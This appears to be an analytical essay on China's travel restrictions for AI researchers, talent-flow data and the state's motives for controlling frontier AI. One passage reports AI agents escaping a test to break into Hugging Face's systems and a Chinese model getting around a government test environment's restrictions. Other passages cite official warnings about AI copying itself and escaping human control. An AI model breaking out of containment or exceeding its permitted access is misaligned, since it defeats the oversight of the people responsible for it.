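In October 2026 The New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey, according to the summary of its article in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Readers could easily take this to mean that hardly any Chinese researchers go home.

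The ratio does not measure that. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is the source of the ratio. Ma and Yang compared the countries where more than 10,000 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 took their first degrees with the countries where they now work. They explain that the equivalent ratio for 2022, 46 to 1, compares people of Chinese origin in the United States with people of American origin in China, where "origin" means the place of the first degree.

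| Researcher | Does the ratio count them? |
|---|---|
| First degree in China, now works in the US | Yes, among the 30 |
| First degree in the US, now works in China | Yes, as the 1 |
| First degree in China, doctorate in the US, now works in China | No |
| First degree in a third country, now works in China | No |

Yang Zhilin belongs in the third row, as do most of the people whom Chinese companies try to bring home. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, an account by the Indian news agency IANS, describes the one researcher as having moved from the United States to China, a description that would include returnees like Yang.

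The ratio also counts somebody who left Beijing for an American doctorate in 2004 the same as somebody who left in 2024, so it doesn't measure moves made in 2025. Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, pointed out that most of these researchers had decided years ago to study or work in America, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài*, a Vietnamese account of the Times article. Recent American visa limits and China's travel controls may therefore have had little effect on the ratio so far.

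The ratio is good evidence that China attracts very few researchers who began their education in America, but we can infer little from it about how many Chinese researchers want to leave.

### More of them stay in China

Ma and Yang's retention figures are more useful. The share of the researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang give a roughly comparable figure of 37 per cent for 2019. On these numbers, the share rose by 20 percentage points from 2019 to 2022 and by 12 from 2022 to 2025, so most of the increase came before the first reported advice against travel to the United States. The pandemic probably explains some of the early rise, since both countries restricted travel.

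The Economist found a similar change in its own analysis of NeurIPS authors. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, the share staying in China to study and do research rose from 30 per cent in 2019 to 68 per cent in 2025, and the share returning from abroad rose from 12 to 28 per cent.

Ma and Yang suggest two likely reasons for their result. Graduates can more easily find jobs in China's booming AI industry, and American visa rules have made it harder for them to leave, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Kevin Xu, who runs the investment fund Interconnected Capital, told The New York Times that a job at DeepSeek can now be as prestigious as one at OpenAI. Five years ago, he said, the choice was more often between companies like Google and Tencent. Xu also mentioned the state's tighter control over the movements of important AI staff,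 but he did not estimate how much it had contributed.

The United States still attracts Chinese researchers. The share of its AI researchers with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. This is compatible with more of them staying in China, because people with Chinese first degrees rose from 46 to 57 per cent of the whole sample, while the share of the sample working in the United States fell.

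#### Researchers who never left

DeepSeek's staff are the best-studied example of home-grown talent. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the careers of the 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. They could trace 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5 per cent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, as far as the records showed. The same was true of ten of the 31 core team members who contributed to all seven papers. The other 21 had either some recorded experience abroad or careers that could not be traced.

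Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives a higher figure, reporting from Ma and Yang's data that 97 per cent of the roughly 4,100 researchers working in China were "trained there". But the data assign people to a country by their first degree, so the figure includes anyone who studied in Beijing, took a doctorate in California and came back.

Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Sheehan and Zhuang, who started with people working in America, found that ten per cent had left. The two results are compatible because Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would naturally be in China.

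#### What the figures can show about the controls

There is very little evidence so far on whether the controls keep talent in China. Ma and Yang recorded where people worked in the year after the conference, according to Hindustan Times, so some of their 2025 data may describe jobs held in 2026. But Bloomberg reported the approval rule only in May 2026, and people rarely move country within weeks of a policy change.

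The sample also contains too many academics and too few people from industry, where the controls are strongest. It depends on researchers keeping their own online profiles up to date. An engineer who builds models at Alibaba and rarely publishes may not be in it at all. Keeping a hundred such engineers in China would hardly change the national retention rate.

The controls also cannot do much about people who have already left. Of the 5,903 researchers in the sample with first degrees from China, about 1,800 worked outside the country.

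### Do the controls hold people and protect know-how?

American companies can use high pay to hire the people China most wants to keep. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine of the ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, that some were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He wasn't surprised that China wanted to stop people leaving. Few Chinese laboratories could match such an offer in cash. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese AI and chip companies have been giving engineers shares to keep them. DeepSeek's founder reportedly asked his investors not to recruit his staff.

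A permission rule would make it harder to accept an American offer. A researcher can interview by video, but she has to travel to take the job, and under the rule she must first give officials a reason for the trip. If her husband and children need permission too, she may have to leave without them. Even a delay would help her old employer, since what she knows would probably be less useful to an American competitor after a year.

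American visa policy helps China keep people. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The fee would barely matter to a company offering a star researcher $50 million, but it might well stop a start-up from hiring a new graduate. The visa limits therefore probably do more to keep junior researchers in China, while the exit rule targets senior people whom a fee would not deter.

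Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton University, told CNN, in a report republished by Egypt Independent, that Chinese universities saw the changes in America as "a gift from Trump" that would help them recruit. He was talking about cuts to research budgets and political pressure on universities as well as visas.

All this makes it plausible that the controls keep some people in China, but nobody has reported that a researcher lost or turned down a foreign job because officials refused her permission to travel. The founders of Manus did have to stay in China for months, but that was under an exit ban.

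Many of the restricted people may never have wanted to leave. When Microsoft offered transfers to engineers in China in 2024, only about a third accepted. If engineers at Chinese laboratories feel the same way, a travel rule would inconvenience about two people who would have stayed anyway for each person it might keep from leaving.

There is even less public evidence that the controls protect know-how. Press reports mention officials' fear of leaks but do not identify any leak that a travelling researcher caused or that the rule prevented. Someone determined to pass on a training method could do it by video call from Hangzhou. The rule is more likely to stop accidental leaks, such as an engineer saying too much over dinner at a workshop.

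### How the controls could backfire

Engineers might leave before they become important enough for officials to restrict them. A promising student can see that she may lose the freedom to travel if she succeeds, so if she wants to live abroad one day, it is safer to go at 24 than at 34. Students make up 47 per cent of China's top AI researchers, compared with 30 per cent in Western countries, according to figures from the data company Digital Science cited by VnEconomy.

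This is only a prediction. No survey has asked Chinese students whether the controls affect their plans, and up to 2025 a growing share of them stayed. The American visa limits also fall hardest on this group, so those who do leave early may choose a country other than the United States. Singapore is an obvious candidate. Between 2022 and 2025, its two main universities rose from 25th and 29th to 13th and 16th in Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions, although the ranking does not show how many of their researchers came from China.

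#### Researchers who might have come home

There is slightly better evidence that some people abroad will not return. Walsh thought China had done a "very good job" of bringing its AI talent back in recent years, but said that these returns might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese scientist at Google who is considering a job in Beijing has to ask whether he could leave again if the job went badly or his daughter wanted to study in London. Several entrepreneurs in Singapore have cited the family restrictions, but a few interviews with founders cannot show how common this concern is among researchers.

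Some prominent people have gone back regardless. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025, the year the first travel advice became public. But he decided before anyone had reported the approval rule, so the next few senior appointments from abroad will be more informative.

China could lose a great deal if few researchers returned from abroad. Johnston and Zegart found that 80 DeepSeek authors had worked or studied at an American institution. These 80 were the most accomplished group in the study, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China. DeepSeek has therefore benefited from the movement of people that the controls restrict.

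Chinese companies also look for such people abroad. Ant Group, ByteDance, the online shop Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou have gone to NeurIPS to recruit returnees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If their leading engineers could not travel, the companies could still send personnel managers, but a good candidate would probably rather hear about the work from someone who does it.

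#### New companies and foreign recruits

The controls may lead founders to start companies elsewhere, as some observers predicted after the Manus case. The entrepreneurs in Singapore are some evidence for this, but other founders reportedly cancelled plans to leave, and no one has counted either group. It is also hard to separate the effect of the controls from other reasons for leaving, such as access to American capital and chips.

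Foreign recruitment was weak before the controls began. The Straits Times reports that over the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants. Yet the 97 per cent figure implies that only a little over 100 of the 4,100 researchers working in China took their first degree in another country. Xu told The New York Times that China's culture and digital environment were difficult for any outsider to join. Language and money are also obstacles. There are no reports that the approval rule applies to foreign employees, so its effect on them would be indirect. For example, a Canadian might hesitate to join a laboratory whose best people could not come to a conference with her, but there is no evidence yet that anyone has turned down a job for this reason.

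### Informal exchange and AI safety

For decades people moved in both directions between the American and Chinese AI industries. Li Yaqi, who studies the two countries' technology policies at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, calls this "brain circulation". She said in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that it trained researchers, built companies and "kept each side legible to the other". For example, an engineer who has worked in both countries can often tell whether a rival's announcement is a real advance or just marketing.

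Papers and open models can replace only part of this, and Li expects tacit knowledge to stop spreading. China would lose knowledge too, because an engineer who can't tell foreigners about her work at a workshop can't hear about theirs either.

*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) reports Li's prediction that elite researchers and founders might still have the money and contacts to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs would move less. That seems reasonable for visa rules, which hurt people without a rich employer. But Chinese officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by how important they are, so those controls mainly affect senior people. If both sets of restrictions last, senior researchers may struggle to leave China, while students have trouble getting into the United States.

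Nobody has measured how much exchange has already stopped. Large Chinese companies still publish at international conferences, and researchers can talk online, though they may be less frank on a video call that someone could record.

There is no documented case of the controls keeping a Chinese researcher away from an international meeting on AI safety. The closest case is Liang Wenfeng's refusal to attend the Paris summit, which may have been his own decision. The summit series began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on AI safety, but by Paris the agenda had broadened to include investment and public benefit.

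The controls could still affect such meetings even if someone from China attends. Much of what safety researchers want to discuss is unpublished, such as a test in which a model behaved dangerously or a safeguard that failed, and the people who know about it work at the laboratories. If a DeepSeek engineer could not get permission to attend, the organisers might instead invite a professor from Tsinghua University, who might not know how DeepSeek tests its models.

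Organisers can avoid the travel restrictions by holding meetings in China. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, took place in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. A researcher on the list would not need permission to leave the country for a meeting there, although her employer might still limit what she could say.

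## What do the controls show about how the state sees frontier AI?

No Chinese official has publicly explained why some AI researchers and founders need permission to go abroad, or even confirmed that they do. Any account of the government's motives is therefore an inference from the pattern of the controls and from what leaders say about AI in general. The pattern best fits a government that sees frontier AI as valuable know-how, much of it held by a few people, and protects it with methods it already used on other experts. The pattern is weak evidence that officials fear AI itself.

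### Five explanations

In a May 2026 article carried by The Straits Times, Bloomberg's reporters read the approval rule as a sign that China now sees elite AI engineers as strategic assets. On this view, officials care about these few people because only they know how to build the best models.

The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reasons for the 2025 advice, which suggests that China is trying to stop foreigners from hiring its engineers and buying its companies. It omits another fear mentioned by The Wall Street Journal's sources, that a foreign government might detain an executive and use him as a bargaining chip. Bloomberg's September article, in The Business Times, adds that officials became more afraid of losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus.

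Andrew Nusca of Fortune pointed out that China had held the passports of academics, public employees and state-company executives for years, and that only the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private business were new. Officials may simply be treating AI, now that it has become important, the way they treat other important industries.

The remaining possibility is that the authorities worry about people misusing AI or about AI escaping human control. None of the sources in the travel reports gave this reason, but senior officials raised both dangers repeatedly in 2026, so this explanation is worth testing in the same way as the others.

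| If officials mainly... | Who would need permission? | For which trips? | When would controls tighten? | Would they cover relatives? | Would other industries have them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want to protect know-how | People who know how to build the best models, whatever their rank | All, but especially long stays | As Chinese models improve | Yes, so that people come back | Yes, wherever China has know-how that others lack |
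| fear arrests abroad | Founders and well-known executives | To countries that might arrest someone for Washington | When legal disputes with the US get worse | Possibly | Yes, if the US is pursuing their companies |
| want to stop foreign purchases and recruitment | Founders, and researchers whom foreign companies want | To wherever the buyers and recruiters are | After the Manus sale | Yes, since a family that travels together can emigrate | Yes, if foreigners are buying or hiring |
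| are following their usual practice | People above a certain rank or in certain posts | All | Once the industry matters enough | Yes, as in the state sector | Yes |
| fear misuse or loss of control | People who work on dangerous capabilities | All | After safety incidents | No obvious reason to | Only dangerous ones |

### Testing the explanations

Officials reportedly chose founders, researchers and executives by their importance to the country, which fits a wish to protect know-how. A government that was only extending its usual practice would have found it easier to choose by rank, as universities do. But Bloomberg could not find out how junior the people on the list were. If most of them run companies, the list would fit a fear of arrests or takeovers equally well. Finding many unknown young engineers on it would be strong evidence against fear of arrests as the main motive, because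 they would make poor bargaining chips.

Nobody has reported that officials look for people who build hacking tools or know how to remove a model's safeguards. A government mainly worried about misuse would presumably start with them.

The destinations covered by the 2026 rule suggest that officials worry about more than arrests abroad. The 2025 advice covered the United States and its allies, which fits a fear of arrests very well, but Bloomberg reported no exempt destinations under the 2026 rule. Fear of arrests could still explain part of that wider coverage, because the United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, including Thailand and Singapore, and a cautious official might want to know about a holiday in either. An official worried only about arrests would have much less reason to ask about a trip to Russia, which has no such treaty.

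Chinese officials may still have new reasons to worry about legal trouble abroad. American officials have announced plans to investigate Chinese AI companies for "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a rival's model, and have talked of sanctions for theft of intellectual property. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, accused Washington of stigmatising Chinese companies on fabricated grounds. The plans concern companies rather than individuals, but Meng Wanzhou's arrest also grew out of an investigation of her company.

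#### Before and after Manus

DeepSeek was reportedly collecting passports nine months before Meta announced its purchase of Manus, so the sale cannot be why the controls began. At most, it explains why they became stricter in 2026.

If officials were reacting to Manus, it seems likelier that they feared losing people than losing ownership of the company. A travel rule is an odd way to prevent a sale, because a founder can sell his company without leaving China. The state also has better tools for blocking sales. ChinaTalk points out that a deal like Meta's would need an export licence once the October 2026 draft catalogue takes effect, even if the company had already moved abroad. A travel rule is better suited to preventing recruitment, since an engineer normally has to leave China to take a job in California.

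The timing of the controls doesn't fit well with a reaction to AI accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Bloomberg had reported the approval rule in May, before either incident. The family restrictions came after both incidents and two weeks after China published a new AI safety framework, but Order No. 841 had also taken effect two weeks earlier, so their timing doesn't show what prompted them.

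#### Families and other industries

Restricting spouses and children also fits most of the explanations, so it does little to show which is right. It gives an engineer a reason to come home, which helps whether officials fear that she will reveal what she knows or that a foreign company will hire her. It follows the practice at state companies and universities, and it could protect a founder's daughter from arrest abroad. Only a fear of AI itself does not particularly explain the family restrictions, since keeping an engineer's family in China does not make her models safer.

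Restrictions on AI researchers do not necessarily show that the state fears losing control of AI, because it evidently restricts people in other industries too. Officials were reportedly listing rare-earth specialists, and collecting some of their passports, almost a year before the AI rule, although rare earths pose no such risk. Some chip executives' families now also need permission to travel.

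The range of destinations and the treatment of rare earths are therefore the most useful evidence for telling the possible motives apart, while the family rule and the choice of Alibaba and DeepSeek would fit nearly any of them. The desire to protect know-how fits the evidence best. It is also compatible with Nusca's point about usual practice, since the state could be using a familiar method, collecting passports, to protect know-how. The fear of arrests probably mattered more in 2025 than in 2026, and Manus may have sped up the controls.

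### What officials say about their motives

The closest thing to an official explanation concerns technology exports and does not mention researchers' travel. In October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the technology export catalogue and published answers to reporters' questions, which IT之家 reproduced. The ministry called the revision routine, part of a practice dating from 2001, and said it was not aimed at any country. It said it wanted to prevent loss of control and the improper spread of technology, and noted that other major economies also had export controls.

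The ministry said it aimed to keep AI safe and controllable and to encourage open source. It gave the example of software that writes and alters malicious code by itself, which someone could use to attack infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. In the wrong hands, such tools could threaten "national security and the shared security of humanity", as Global Times put it in English.

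That is a good reason to ban the export of hacking tools, but a less convincing one to license the core technology of large models. Under the draft, foreign customers could still use a restricted model online, and a company that wanted to publish one would get almost automatic permission. Someone planning to misuse a model could do so either way. By contrast, the American news site KSL.com reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, though it later lifted the restrictions. The Chinese draft leaves most uses alone and controls transfers of the technology behind a model.

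The ministry also promised to take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for industrial secrets, which lose their value as competitors catch up, but a tool for attacking power stations can remain dangerous long after somebody has built a better one. The ministry did not list protecting China's competitive position among its reasons, but parts of the draft seem designed to protect it.

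#### Xi Jinping on AI

Xi has described AI as a matter of national strength for years. In October 2018 he spoke about it at a study session of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Party. He called AI a strategic technology, a strategic resource and a means of winning the initiative in global technological competition, according to Xinhua's *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* (2026). The Politburo held another session on AI in April 2025, and 聯合新聞網 reports that no other frontier technology has had two.

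The second session came two months after the Journal reported the advice against travel to the United States. Xi called for self-reliance and for mobilising resources nationwide, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). He also asked for new laws and better monitoring of AI risks, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In February 2026 he told researchers and company leaders in Beijing that technological self-reliance was the key to building a powerful modern country, People's Daily Online reported.

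Self-reliance explains why engineers matter to Xi and why he would want to keep the best ones. But it could equally lead a government to pay them more, and the Xinhua article on his policy does not mention stopping anyone from leaving. It discusses talent in terms of education, from AI lessons in schools to the training of specialists.

Xi took a different tone with foreign guests when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to share open-source technology, keep AI "always under human control" and oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. With the last request, he was presumably referring to American export controls. Two months later, however, Bloomberg reported that, on grounds of state security, Chinese executives' children needed permission for short trips abroad.

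#### The essay in Qiushi

The strongest official warning about AI itself came in November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Party's theory journal Qiushi under the name Qing Yuan, says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival.

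This is a single sentence in a long essay on international cooperation, and it follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants better monitoring, emergency plans and firm safety limits, but also room for companies to experiment. The essay does not propose slowing AI down or keeping researchers at home. It also criticizes countries that impose one-sided export controls, although China had proposed some of its own a month earlier.

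Readers disagree about how much the sentence means. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that others may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The sentence could also be read differently because of its timing, since the essay appeared three days before Xi discussed AI with Donald Trump in Shenzhen. But Qiushi's editors stood by the warning, repeating it word for word in a shorter article on the journal's website on 27 November.

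The idea had appeared in official documents before. The Straits Times reports that a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 raised the possibility that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version described a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website connected this to human survival. In September 2026, after researchers at American companies had warned of similar dangers, the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

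Others in China are less worried. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to have such problems yet. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks".

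Chinese officials warn about losing control of AI often enough to show that the risk is part of the government's thinking, but it is not a reason to stop an engineer from visiting Singapore. If she moved to an American laboratory, it would already have more capable models than China's, so keeping her in Hangzhou would do very little to prevent that laboratory from building a dangerous AI. It would do much more to prevent the laboratory from learning how her old employer trains good models with fewer chips.

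### Why publish the models but restrict the people?

Anyone in Singapore can download a DeepSeek model, but the engineer who trained it may need permission to go there and talk about it. At first sight, it seems strange to let the company put its technology on the internet if that technology is too important to leave the country in someone's head.

The best-known answer is that the state wants to protect researchers' tacit knowledge. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it and adapt it to new tasks, but cannot work out from them how the team chose its data, which methods it tried and abandoned, or how it noticed that a training run was going wrong. A competitor would need to know these things to build the next model. Some are hard to write down because engineers recognise a problem from experience and could not give a complete rule for spotting it.

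In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None had succeeded by following published papers alone. The laboratories that got theirs working had been in contact with people who had already built one. If training a large model is at all similar, a state could release a model's weights and still lose know-how when the engineers left.

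Concern about tacit knowledge explains the restrictions on some trips better than others. People usually pass on such knowledge by working together for weeks or months, so officials have good reason to worry about an engineer who takes a job at Google. She could hardly pass on much during a short holiday in Thailand. Restricting short trips makes sense only if officials fear that she will not return, or that she will reveal something specific while away.

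An engineer could reveal plenty of specific information in one sentence, such as the next model's size, its weaknesses or the number of chips used to train it. This information is unpublished, but she could easily write it down, so it isn't tacit.

The commerce ministry's draft is lenient toward open releases but not toward transfers of unpublished core technology. Officials can support openness and still want to control what a company has not chosen to publish. The company decides what goes into a release, but an engineer speaking at a workshop may disclose things the company would have left out.

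China also benefits when its companies release model weights. ChinaTalk argues that openness has been the "secret sauce" of Chinese AI companies because it has won them trust, fame and users around the world, though it has cost them revenue. Chinese officials can enjoy those benefits while the engineers stay at home, but they get nothing comparable when an engineer joins a foreign competitor.

#### Could it be a lack of coordination?

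Different agencies may want different things. The commerce ministry has to consider trade and Chinese companies' sales abroad. The Ministry of State Security looks for leaks, and the NDRC dealt with Manus. A security official could put an engineer on the travel list without asking whether her company was about to publish its model, and a commerce official could approve the release without knowing the list existed.

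This explanation is plausible, especially because nobody has identified the agencies behind the travel rule. Coordination problems would also explain some odd details, such as a rule that seems to cover holidays. But they aren't needed to explain the main contrast, since one document by two ministries already welcomes open releases and restricts unpublished methods. The commerce ministry also said it had consulted other regulators and leading companies before publishing the draft. The best-supported explanation is that the controls are meant to protect unpublished work, and tacit knowledge is an additional reason to keep people from moving abroad for good.

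### Is AI a matter of state security?

Beijing arguably now puts frontier AI in the same class as its most sensitive technologies. Bloomberg described the work of the executives whose families need permission as "paramount to state security", and compared their treatment with that of nuclear scientists. The state imposed these controls on people at private companies, some of whom may never have worked on a government project. The Straits Times reports that on 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. If he believes that, he probably also sees the people who build China's own models as part of its defences.

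However, Chinese officials use the word "security" very broadly. In the same set of answers, the commerce ministry cited national security as its reason for restricting large-scale methods of making polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels. It argued that solar technology had growing uses in defence and space. The security label therefore does not show that officials consider AI unusually dangerous.

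Xi may not accept the distinction between economics and security. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which he said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". ChinaTalk still divides the October draft by purpose, treating the controls on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters as mainly about intellectual property, and those on training data and hacking tools as mainly about state security. By that division, the engineers on the travel list would mostly be working on technology that China protects for its economic value.

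Several analysts also gave economic or political reasons for the draft. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors disagreed with the ministry that it was routine and was struck that AI, solar power and biotechnology are all industries where China has a growing edge, The Straits Times reported. Lian Jye Su, a chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought China was responding to Western countries' demands for control over their own technology, according to KSL.com. These analysts were discussing exports, not travel, so their views support an economic reading of the travel controls only if both policies have the same purpose.

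Local officials' caution could also explain some of the controls. The 2025 travel advice reportedly came from officials in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang. An official in Hangzhou had good personal reasons to discourage DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, from travelling, because the official could have been blamed if an American prosecutor had arrested Liang, but not if Liang had missed a conference. This explains verbal advice in a few technology centres better than it explains the later list, for which the authorities, according to Bloomberg, judged people by their importance to the whole country.

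On balance, the controls show that officials think losing certain AI researchers and founders would hurt China badly. It is much harder to tell whether they expect the damage to be mainly commercial or military, and they may not have felt a need to decide.

### Do travel limits show that leaders expect superintelligence?

The travel limits cannot show that China's leaders expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, because a government that didn't expect it would still have good reasons to impose them. Some Western observers nevertheless take China's interest in AI researchers as a sign that its leaders do expect it.

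The travel limits are only weak evidence that China's leaders expect superintelligence, as a rough calculation with invented but reasonable figures shows. Suppose that leaders who expected superintelligence would be 90 per cent likely to restrict their top researchers' travel. Leaders who thought of AI only as a very important industry might be 70 per cent likely to do so, given how China's leaders have treated rare-earth specialists. Someone who had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that China's leaders expected superintelligence should then raise it to 12.5 per cent on learning of the limits. The limits would justify a bigger change only if leaders with more ordinary expectations would be unlikely to impose them.

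The treatment of open models suggests, if anything, that the state does not expect its laboratories to build a decisive and dangerous technology within a few years. A government that expected this would probably hesitate to let them publish their best work on nearly automatic terms. But this evidence is not conclusive either. Officials might think that today's models are safe to share and plan to stop the releases later, or they might believe, like Eric Xu, that Chinese companies have not yet reached the dangerous part.

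China's leaders may also see AI differently from its engineers. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect machines to match people at most kinds of work, but not to far surpass them. A government that shared this expectation would still have strong reason to keep its engineers at home, because machines that could do most people's jobs would be very valuable.
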